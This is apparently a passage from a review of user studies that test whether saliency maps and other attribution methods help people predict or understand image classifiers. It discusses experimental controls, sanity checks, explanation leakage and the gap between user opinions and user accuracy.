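In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess an image classifier's mistakes. The workers saw a photograph and its correct label, read that an algorithm had mislabeled it, and chose which of five labels they thought the algorithm had given it. Some also saw five maps made with the attribution methods Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and Extremal Perturbation. The last of these searches for a small part of the photograph that is enough to preserve the model's output.

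People did worse with the maps. In the first experiment, they were right 81% of the time without maps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, which could account for part of the gap. In a second experiment, separate groups of workers judged the same 200 photographs. Accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

The scores without maps are high because Shen and Huang drew the four distractors at random from 1,000 labels. If a network mistakes a wolf for a husky and the other options are a teapot, a canoe, a violin and a bus, people can pick "husky" without knowing anything about the network. Nearly all of the drop in the second experiment came from such lookalike errors, which occurred in 112 of the 200 photographs. Accuracy on them was 84% without maps and 66% with them, so the maps apparently led people away from an obvious answer.

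Accuracy was slightly higher with maps when the network had identified a different object in the photograph or used only part of the right one. Maps should help in those cases because they show which part of the photograph the network used, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Distractors that resembled the object would have made the task harder without maps, so maps could have improved accuracy more.

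In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a model's label for each photograph and asked whether it was correct. This tests whether people can spot the model's errors, but it isn't forward simulation, because they can see the model's output. Each of 320 people judged 30 photographs. Everyone also saw the model's confidence score, and most saw one type of explanation.

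| Explanation | Correct, 1,000 mixed categories | Correct, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The program that mapped the most conspicuous object had no information about the classifier, yet its maps worked about as well as Grad-CAM's. People who saw Grad-CAM maps therefore don't seem to have learned much from them about this particular model. Similar photographs helped most on mixed categories but lowered accuracy on dogs, perhaps because laypeople cannot tell closely related breeds apart.

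The model's label was wrong for about two-thirds of the photographs, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often the model is right in ordinary use. After this adjustment, people with heatmaps did about 2 to 4 points better on the mixed categories than people with only the confidence score, but so did people whose heatmaps were made without using the model.

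### Showing more than one heatmap can

A network can often classify a photograph from any one of several parts of it, but a single heatmap can hide this. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80% of the photographs, and many photographs had two or more separate sets.

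Their alternative, a structured attention graph, is a diagram with up to three such sets at the top. Below each set, the diagram shows versions with one patch removed, then another, each labelled with the network's confidence. A reader can see, for example, that the network still recognises a goldfinch without its wing but not without its head.

To test the graphs, Shitole and colleagues showed students two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy the network would more confidently assign to the photograph's original class. There were three groups of 20 students, and each student answered ten questions, so guessing would give five right answers on average. Students averaged 8.6 right answers with the graphs, 5.4 with heatmaps from a method called I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM.

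This is a very large improvement, but the graphs contained much of the answer. They listed the network's measured confidence for partly covered versions of the same photograph, and students could click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. A group without the clicking feature did worse, though still better than the heatmap groups. The study supports using these graphs to learn how a network depends on the parts of one photograph, but it doesn't show that people who have studied the graphs can predict the network's output for a different photograph.

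### How accurate the map has to be

A heatmap may fail to help because people can't use it or because it misrepresents the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by simulating both the data and the model. They generated jagged curves and hid a peak or a valley at a random place in each. Peaks belonged to class A and valleys to class B, and participants predicted which class the model would choose. The heatmap marked the place but not the class, so it could not reveal the answer.

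The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. The map stayed on screen throughout. For some groups, the researchers shifted it so that it only partly overlapped with the right place.

| Overlap of the map with the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so maps with an overlap of 70% or less were nearly useless. The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance. Even with perfect maps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near 50%, and only 14 of 51 could correctly describe what separated the two classes. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

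A faithful map is therefore not enough for many people to predict the model's output, at least after 20 practice trials. The map showed them where to look, but they still had to notice that the direction of the bump mattered. The task used curves because people can often solve image tasks by recognising what is in the picture, so the percentages may not apply to photographs.

### Learning from maps and predicting without them

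In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) removed the maps before testing people. Participants saw five photographs with the network's label for each, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs. They did this three times and could look back at the examples during the tests.

The researchers used three pairs of classes. One network told huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow. Another separated two plant families whose leaves are hard to tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the networks' labels were wrong, so that participants could not score well just by recognising the animal.

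Each condition had about 30 people per pair of classes. One group saw no maps. As a control condition, another saw maps from a program that marks conspicuous regions without using the network, in case any map at all makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues measured how useful a method was by dividing the accuracy with its maps by the accuracy without maps, after *K* examples:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples with maps}}{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples without maps}}$$

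The utility score combines the results of the three tests. A score above 1 means people did better with the maps. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, with the utility score in brackets.

| Maps shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Conspicuous regions (control) | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
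| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements on huskies and wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The control maps did not help on any of the three, so the improvements came from what the maps showed rather than from extra attention.

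Utility is a ratio, so it understates improvements on easier tasks. Perfect accuracy would give a utility of 1.62 on huskies and wolves but 1.33 on leaves. SmoothGrad's utility is higher on huskies and wolves, but SmoothGrad closed about 32% of the gap between the no-map group's accuracy and perfect accuracy there, compared with 40% on leaves.

Colin and colleagues think that maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there, the same limit that makes it hard to guess questions from heatmaps. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, but three pairs of classes are too few to rule out other differences between the pairs. Differences in faithfulness don't seem to explain the failure, because the methods that scored best on a standard faithfulness test were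 among the least useful on huskies and leaves.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* also showed maps only for example images. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw maps for those examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without. The difference amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per person and was only just statistically significant.

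Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, which seem to describe only the people who saw maps. If so, the maps would have helped only when the network was wrong, raising accuracy from about 30% to 44% on missed animals and from about 45% to 49% on false detections.

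This improvement would be more useful than the average suggests, although people still did worse on errors than a coin toss would have. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time. The maps also changed which features people thought mattered. Features that a map can mark, such as legs or outlines, made up 83.9% of those that people with maps mentioned, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. That could mislead people when a network is sensitive to lighting or contrast, which a map can't show by marking a region.

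### The same maps in both designs

Im and colleagues compared the two designs with 42 people who had some experience of machine learning. In one task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether a photograph contained a bus or train. One of the networks had learned from wrong labels and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether a network would change its answer after the researchers blurred part of the photograph. Each group had five to seven people.

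| Maps | When people saw them | Correct, choosing a network | Correct, effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

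The researchers drew the "oracle" maps by simple rules, not with an attribution method, to find out how much a map could help at best. In the first task, a network's map highlighted a vehicle, if there was one, when the network detected a bus or train, and some other object when it didn't. When both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one's map had the brighter highlight. Comparing the two maps therefore always revealed the right choice. People shown these maps were still wrong about a quarter of the time, and their advantage over the group without maps could be due to chance. In *HIVE*, participants likewise failed to find BagNet's prediction by choosing the reddest map.

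None of the differences from the no-map group were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a useful effect, so it can't show that the maps were useless. It also can't settle which design is better. People did far better with SmoothGrad on the examples only than with SmoothGrad throughout, but those groups had just five and six people, and with Grad-CAM there was almost no difference between the two designs.

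The participants' comments suggest why showing people a map might do harm. When the test had no maps, 38.9% of people mentioned matching the photograph to similar examples, compared with only 5.6% when it had maps. Some people with maps described only how they read each one. In the blurring task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring didn't change the network's answer when it had detected no bus or train. Only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned this. As in Shen and Huang's study, the maps may have distracted people from a simple clue.

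### Trust, ability and mathematical scores

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of evaluating the same maps: asking people's opinions, testing what people could predict, and computing mathematical scores. They analysed answers from 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). LIME changes parts of a photograph, measures how the model's output changes, and highlights the parts that matter most.

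The study had 12 trials, each about one class of object. Participants saw three photographs of the class with their maps and estimated what percentage of such photographs the network would classify correctly. They then predicted whether the network would be right about each of six more photographs. At the end, they rated their trust and satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
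|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated percentage | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the network | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Mathematical scores on which it was best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between methods, but people using Grad-CAM estimated the network's accuracy better than both other groups. They also made fewer wrong predictions than people using LIME, though their lead over people using Guided Backpropagation on that measure could be due to chance. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would come first for both ratings and ability.

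All three groups did poorly in absolute terms, and they might have done better by ignoring the maps. Tossing a coin would give 50% wrong predictions. A smaller network of the same family, used by Nguyen and colleagues, was right on 73% of photographs from the same collection, so if the six photographs in each trial were typical, someone who always answered "right" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. No group worked without maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped.

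Part of Grad-CAM's lead may also come from how the maps were presented. Its heatmaps lay over the visible photograph, while LIME's maps had a faint background and Guided Backpropagation's had none. All participants saw the original photographs above the maps, which should have reduced this advantage.

The seven mathematical scores covered four properties. Three measured faithfulness, for example by deleting the pixels marked as most important. The others measured how simple a map was, how much it changed when the photograph changed slightly, and how much of its heat lay on the labelled object. Guided Backpropagation did best overall, including on two of the three faithfulness scores. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps hardly change with the class, so a method can evidently do well on these scores without showing why the network chose one class over another.

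Kares and colleagues then checked whether people estimated the network's accuracy better on trials where the maps had better scores. Of the 21 possible relationships between the seven scores and people's estimates across the three methods, twelve were statistically significant. In seven of those twelve, better scores went with worse estimates. For Grad-CAM and LIME, for instance, people made better estimates when the maps changed more after a slight change to the photograph, although researchers usually count such sensitivity as a fault.

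Deletion and heat on the labelled object had the most consistent results, each showing the expected relationship for two of the three methods. But all of these relationships are based on just 12 classes. If people happened to find a few classes easy to judge, any property shared by the maps for those classes would seem to help. The results are a good reason not to replace people with these scores, but they are only weak evidence about which properties make a map helpful.

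### How the results compare with guessing a target

Several attribution methods have gone through both kinds of test, and they don't always rank the same way.

| Method | Guessing the target | Predicting the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Best of nine at matching maps to animals (43.9%, chance 25%) | Best of six on huskies and wolves, no significant help on leaves or foxes |
| Plain gradient | Third of nine (31.7%) | Helped on leaves |
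| Integrated Gradients | Last of nine (22.2%) | Helped on leaves |
| Guided Backpropagation | Below chance with two objects (44.4%, chance 50%) | Not significantly worse than Grad-CAM at predicting errors |

The results conflict most clearly for Integrated Gradients. Samuel and colleagues found that people could not match its maps to the right animal, but Colin and colleagues found that it helped people predict how a network would classify leaves. The difference between the guessing tasks probably explains much of this conflict. A broad heatmap that covers a panda is easy to match to the panda, but to predict the leaf network's answers, people need to notice veins or the leaf's edge, which a finer map can mark.

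The results also depend on the dataset. Grad-CAM did so well on huskies and wolves because that network relied on the background, which is large enough for even a blurry heatmap to show. If Colin and colleagues had tested only that network, Grad-CAM would have looked like the best method for predicting models in general.

Grad-CAM helped people find a network's prediction in *HIVE* but not in the fox task, probably because the fox task was harder. In *HIVE*, participants could compare four maps on screen, one for each candidate class. In the fox task, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier maps to new photographs without maps. The design of the task may matter more than the animals, since the two fox species look alike but so do many of the birds in *HIVE*.

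The two results for Guided Backpropagation may be compatible. Its maps can't show which of two objects is the target, but people may only need to see how clearly the only labelled object in a photograph stands out to predict whether a network will recognise it.

These comparisons all involve different people, photographs and networks. *Keeping Parts Honest* avoids most of that problem because the same 33 people did two tasks with the same four methods. They picked the true species from four options slightly more often with the new method (43.4%) than with Grad-CAM (40.4%). When they judged whether a single prediction was right, they did best with Grad-CAM, averaging 64.6% across correct and incorrect predictions, compared with 53.4% for the new method. Participants in *HIVE* also judged predictions about birds with Grad-CAM but averaged only 52.6%, so the pilot's higher figure may be partly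 luck.

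## Why a correct guess need not mean a useful explanation

A method can do well in one task and badly in another partly because people can guess correctly in several ways, some of which involve learning nothing about the model. Control conditions can detect most of these, but no single control detects them all.

### Clues outside the explanation

Suppose participants see a photograph of a giraffe on an empty plain, overlaid with a heatmap, and choose between giraffe, zebra, antelope and lion. They will pick giraffe whatever the heatmap highlights, because it is the only animal in the photograph. Researchers can detect this by giving another group the photograph and the options without a heatmap. If that group scores 95%, a score of 96% with heatmaps is hardly evidence that the heatmaps help, although it is far above the 25% expected by chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance*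 (2024), a review of user studies, calls chance perhaps the weakest baseline for assessing saliency maps.

A masked image hides most of the photograph, but people can still guess the answer if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Suppose the visible part is a patch of crinkled green leaf, and the options are cabbage, piano, bus and whale. Participants can pick cabbage because nothing else on the list is green. If the other options were lettuce, spinach and kale, they might do no better than chance. Comparing them with a group that gets no explanation wouldn't reveal this problem, because people who see no part of the photograph have to guess blindly. A better control is a random mask that uncovers an equal area. If people also pick cabbage from a random patch of leaf, their correct guesses don't show that the attribution method chose a useful patch.

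Participants can also learn from earlier trials. Bilgiç and colleagues revealed the right answer after every heatmap, so participants could notice that pale, scattered heat usually goes with "None of them" and score better on later heatmaps. The study doesn't show whether this happened. Learning to read a type of map is legitimate, but ordinary users aren't shown the right answers, so they may read the same maps less well.

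Repeated photographs are a more serious problem. If a participant has seen the dog-and-horse photograph twice and learned that the answers were the dog and the horse, the third answer is probably "None of them", whatever the map looks like. Researchers can test for this with a group that gets the same trials and feedback but no maps. If that group improves just as fast, the feedback explains the improvement.

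### Maps that outline the most prominent object

Suppose participants see only the fine line drawing that an attribution method has made from a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They answer "bird" and score a point. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produce nearly the same drawing for a network that has learned nothing.

They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, (the numbers it had learned) with random ones in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when all the weights were random. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, soon bore no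 relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird remained visible for several steps.

In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of these labels. Such a network can't do better than chance on new images. Its Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit, so a participant could have read "zero" from it.

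Adebayo and colleagues used a very simple network to show how edges can get into a map. The network slides a filter *w*, a 3-by-3 grid of numbers, over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. If *a* is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere, the gradient at pixel *p* is

$$\text{gradient}(p) = \sum_{q \text{ near } p} a_q \, w_{p,q}$$

The sum covers the nine positions *q* in the 3-by-3 block centred on *p*, and *w*<sub>*p,q*</sub> is the filter weight linking *p* to *q*. In a uniform area such as blue sky, the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient, even if *w* consists of random numbers. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and the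 shape of the digit appears whatever the gradient is.

These results cast some doubt on the 2016 two-object task, in which people did best with Guided Grad-CAM. But Guided Grad-CAM's images can't have been mere outlines of the photograph, because people named the target more often than chance. Grad-CAM, which determines which lines remain, passed the check, though that result depends on how researchers measure similarity. By one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 were among those that changed least.

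*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check also depends on the images and the task. It used pictures containing several objects, and compared a network trained to recognise the shape with one trained to recognise the digit. The maps marked the object that determined each network's answer and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check. When a picture contains only one object, a faithful map and a mere outline can look alike, so a failed check doesn't prove that a method is useless everywhere. Researchers still use the original check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

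Adebayo and colleagues tested no participants, but researchers could easily turn their check into a guessing task. Some participants would see maps from the trained network and others maps from a randomised one. If both groups name the bird equally often, their guesses don't depend on anything the network learned. The output of an edge detector, which involves no network, could replace the randomised network's maps. For a photograph with a dog and a horse, researchers can also replace the dog's map with the horse's. People who still answer "dog" are naming the prominent object instead of reading the map.

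### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can also pass on the model's answer directly, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this in written explanations. In one example, the question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation says that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so an observer can choose "exhaustion" without reading the question.

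The researchers wanted to measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, apart from such giveaways. For each item, they compared the observer's success with the question and explanation to the observer's success with the question alone. They called an explanation leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then averaged the gain within the leaking and non-leaking groups and gave both groups equal weight:

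$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is only 5.

This adjustment can reverse a comparison. On a set of common-sense questions, observers predicted the answer 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people and 92.3% of the time with explanations from one of the models. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 and the model's scored −1.3, so the model's explanations apparently helped only by giving away the answer.

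The observer in these tests was another language model. Three of the researchers did its task on 600 items and agreed with it about leakage on 78% of them, but their judgements of whether an explanation helped matched its judgements less closely. Giving leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight is also a weakness when nearly all of them leak. In a second dataset, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half of the score.

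Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since good explanations often make the answer obvious. This matters for masked images, where participants see only the explanation, so every correct answer would count as a leak. A visible snout gives away "dog", but the model may have used it too. The score becomes misleading when participants can work out the answer from which parts are visible, rather than from what those parts show.

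*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows how a guess can be correct even when the explanation isn't useful. It examines methods that train two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector sees a whole image and chooses which pixels to reveal, and the predictor guesses the class from those pixels alone. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while revealing a single pixel of each.

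One pixel can't show a digit. The selector had itself classified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, using a code that the predictor learned during training. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, far more than the ten needed to encode the digits.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being visible. The random masks contained no code, so this network had to rely on what the pixels showed.

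| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the separate network |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X, the researchers' own method, also trains its predictor on random masks. BASE-X works much like REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together, so the gap between them suggests that joint training caused the drop.

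A person who saw one of L2X's pixels would not know which digit it stood for. But if the researchers revealed the answer after every trial, the person might learn that a pixel near the top left means "3" and score well without seeing a digit. People who haven't learned what the pixel positions mean are harder to mislead. When two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last with 3.57.

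To check whether a mask's shape encodes the class in a guessing task, researchers could apply the mask computed for one photograph to another. If people still name the first photograph's class, they must be getting it from the mask's shape. This would also detect cases where there is no code and people simply recognise the outline of the visible region, such as that of a giraffe.

Ordinary attribution methods may also encode the answer in their masks. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) used small logic puzzles, where the researchers could calculate how much information the unmasked inputs retained. Models retrained on the masked data did better than that information allowed, so the masks must have carried some of the answer. It is unclear how much this matters for photographs and human guessers.

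Jethani and colleagues also point out that an explanation can support a correct guess while omitting something the model used. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines which scan is relevant to a patient's risk of dying. An explanation that highlights only the scan may be enough to predict the outcome, but it doesn't show that the blood test mattered. On three artificial datasets with this structure, L2X included the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always included it.

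### Faithful maps that look wrong

A guessing task can also penalise a good explanation. Suppose a network has learned to recognise beagles by the lawns they stand on. A faithful map highlights the grass, so participants asked what the network recognised answer "grass" or "None of them". The researchers mark them wrong because the target was "beagle". A less faithful method that highlights the dog would score higher.

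*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes the same mistake in forward simulation. A saliency map that misses most of the dog leads a person to conclude that the model won't predict "beagle", although it does. If researchers select methods by how often people guess correctly, they will tend to favour maps that hide a model's odd behaviour, which is often what users most need to discover.

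Researchers can fix this by planting a cue, as Kim and colleagues did with their captions. They then mark participants correct for saying that the network relied on the cue, however strange that seems. They also have to check that the network does use the cue, because otherwise the scoring would be wrong again.

### The same map drawn differently

How people read a map depends partly on how researchers draw it. Zhao and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that either show or hide each pixel. Each of 90 people saw only one kind of drawing. In each of 60 trials, they saw nine versions of a map with different settings, such as the threshold for a mask, and selected those that captured the object in the photograph.

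The researchers chose maps that matched the object imperfectly. People accepted more versions as the overlap between map and object increased, but acceptance rose nearly twice as steeply for heatmaps and contours as for masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of nine masks made from the same map. People can discount a faint patch beside the bear in a heatmap, but in a mask the patch looks as important as everything else.

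People also accepted more versions when the map spilled over the object's edges (an average of 3.6 of nine) than when it covered only part of the object (2.4). This fits Samuel and colleagues' suspicion that broad heatmaps have an advantage in guessing tasks. Heatmaps and contours helped broad maps more than masks did, so the choice of drawing could change which attribution method scores best.

The participants judged how well a map fitted a known object rather than guessing a hidden one, so the study doesn't show how much the way a map is drawn affects accuracy in a guessing task. Still, if a study displays one method's maps as heatmaps and another's as masks, its results can't establish whether the methods or the drawing styles caused a difference in scores.

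### Which control detects which problem

| Problem | Control | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The visible picture gives the object away | No explanation | Accuracy stays about the same |
| The distractors are too easy | Random map, or random mask of equal area | Accuracy stays about the same |
| The map outlines the most prominent object | Map from a randomised network, or edge map | Accuracy stays about the same |
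| People ignore the map and name the prominent object | Map for another target in the same photograph | Answers don't change with the map |
| The mask encodes the answer | Shuffled map: a mask laid over a different photograph | People name the class the mask came from |
| Earlier trials teach the answer | No explanation, with the same trials and feedback | Accuracy rises just as fast |
| A faithful map of an odd cue looks wrong | Known planted cue | People name the object and not the cue |
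| The drawing affects the reading | The same map drawn another way | Answers change |

A control should resemble the real explanation in everything except the property being tested. Random specks are a poor control for a smooth heatmap, because people can easily see that something is wrong and may stop trying. A real heatmap from another photograph is more convincing, as are the maps of conspicuous regions that Colin and colleagues used.

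Most of these controls can only provide evidence against an explanation. If people guess better with real maps than with an edge map, the real maps contain information that edges don't, but the model may not have used that information.

### Helpful maps and wrong answers

People's opinions of an explanation don't reliably show whether it helped them. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) tested this with models that score how well two images go together. Participants saw image A and guessed whether the model had rated image B or image C as the better match. One model assessed whether items of clothing suited each other, and the other whether two photographs showed the same kind of animal.

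Each of the 59 participants was in one group and answered ten different questions, so nobody could learn an answer by seeing the same question twice. Some groups saw maps from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and measures how the model's output changes. Others saw random maps, or an attribute such as "golden" or "striped" that the researchers' method, SANE, chose to explain the match.

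| What people saw | Clothing: correct | Clothing: found it helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| RISE maps | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| RISE maps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On clothing, everyone who saw the RISE maps called them helpful, but they guessed worse than people who saw no explanation. Plummer and colleagues suggest that people misunderstood why the maps highlighted certain regions. The group that saw both maps and attributes guessed most accurately on clothing, but was less likely to find its explanations helpful than the groups that saw only maps or only attributes.

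The study was too small to show that the maps did harm. Its seven versions shared 59 people, about eight each, so "everyone" means a handful of people. With about 80 answers per group, chance could easily produce a gap of 9.3 points. The contrast between accuracy and opinion is still instructive, because participants' opinions gave no sign of a problem.

The animal results show why the choice of control matters. RISE maps raised accuracy by 11.8 points compared with no explanation, but by only 3.8 points compared with random maps. The group without explanations scored below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because people's ideas of similarity differed from the model's. This low baseline made the maps look more useful than they were.

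Hase and colleagues found a similar weakness in ratings of written explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether an observer could work out the answer from the explanation alone. The ratings had no clear relationship with how much the explanation improved the observer's prediction.

The largest collection of opinions about explanations of image classifiers is PASTA, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, published in 2026. It contains about 633,000 ratings by 24 annotators and covers 20 explanation methods. The annotators answered six questions:

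- whether the explanation matches how they would explain the class themselves
- whether they can trust it
- whether it is easy to understand
- whether people of different backgrounds could understand it
- how much it changes when someone slightly alters the image
- how much it changes when someone strongly alters an image that the model gets wrong

None of these questions tests what the annotators learned about the model. Asking whether a map matches the annotator's own explanation even penalises a faithful map of the beagle network, since few people would point to the lawn to explain the label "beagle".

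Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings. Its predictions correlated at about 0.5 with the annotators' most common rating on the first two questions and about 0.2 on the rest, compared with 0.72 to 0.85 for individual annotators. When they used the program to pick the best explanation for each image, it chose FullGrad nearly half the time, in line with the annotators' ratings. But in the study by Samuel and colleagues, people who had to match FullGrad's maps to animals scored slightly below chance.

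In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted RISE to produce maps with higher predicted ratings. When they optimised for the rating alone, it rose from 4.13 to 4.32 in one example, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. In a second example, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness fell only from 0.069 to 0.067. A milder adjustment that also gave weight to the model's output reduced faithfulness only slightly in the first example and slightly improved it in the second. The researchers warn that optimising only for preferences ignores what the model does.

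### The case for guessing tasks

Guessing tasks have advantages over collecting opinions. A guess is either right or wrong, so participants can't raise a method's score by being polite or by liking colourful pictures. In the clothing task, a questionnaire alone would have made the RISE maps look like a complete success. Adding a guess to a questionnaire also takes little effort, and Bilgiç and colleagues did so in a study modelled partly on PASTA.

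Guessing tasks are also cheap. Testing whether heatmaps improve radiologists' diagnoses requires radiologists, patients' scans and reliable diagnoses to compare theirs with. A guessing task with laypeople can rule out a method whose heatmaps are unreadable before anyone pays for such a study.

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. A high score in the caption experiment could have come from several sources unrelated to the model, but the near-chance score showed that these people did not learn from these maps a fact that the researchers knew. The cause may be the way the maps were drawn, the instructions or a lack of practice, so a developer can redraw the maps and run the test again before giving up on the method.

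## Comparing accuracy between methods

Even in a study with good controls, one method can score higher than another by chance, because a different group of participants would have answered slightly differently. The user study in *MorphoSHAP*, from September 2026, is a useful example for learning how to check this. Its published figures are enough to redo most of the statistics, and some of the researchers' conclusions are much better supported than others.

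### Four methods and equal areas

MorphoSHAP is an attribution method that divides a photograph into nested shapes and shares credit for the model's output among them, using the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The researchers compared it with Grad-CAM and two relatives of SHAP. One, PartitionSHAP, repeatedly cuts the photograph in half and shares credit among the resulting rectangles. The other, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), uses regions of similar colour instead of rectangles.

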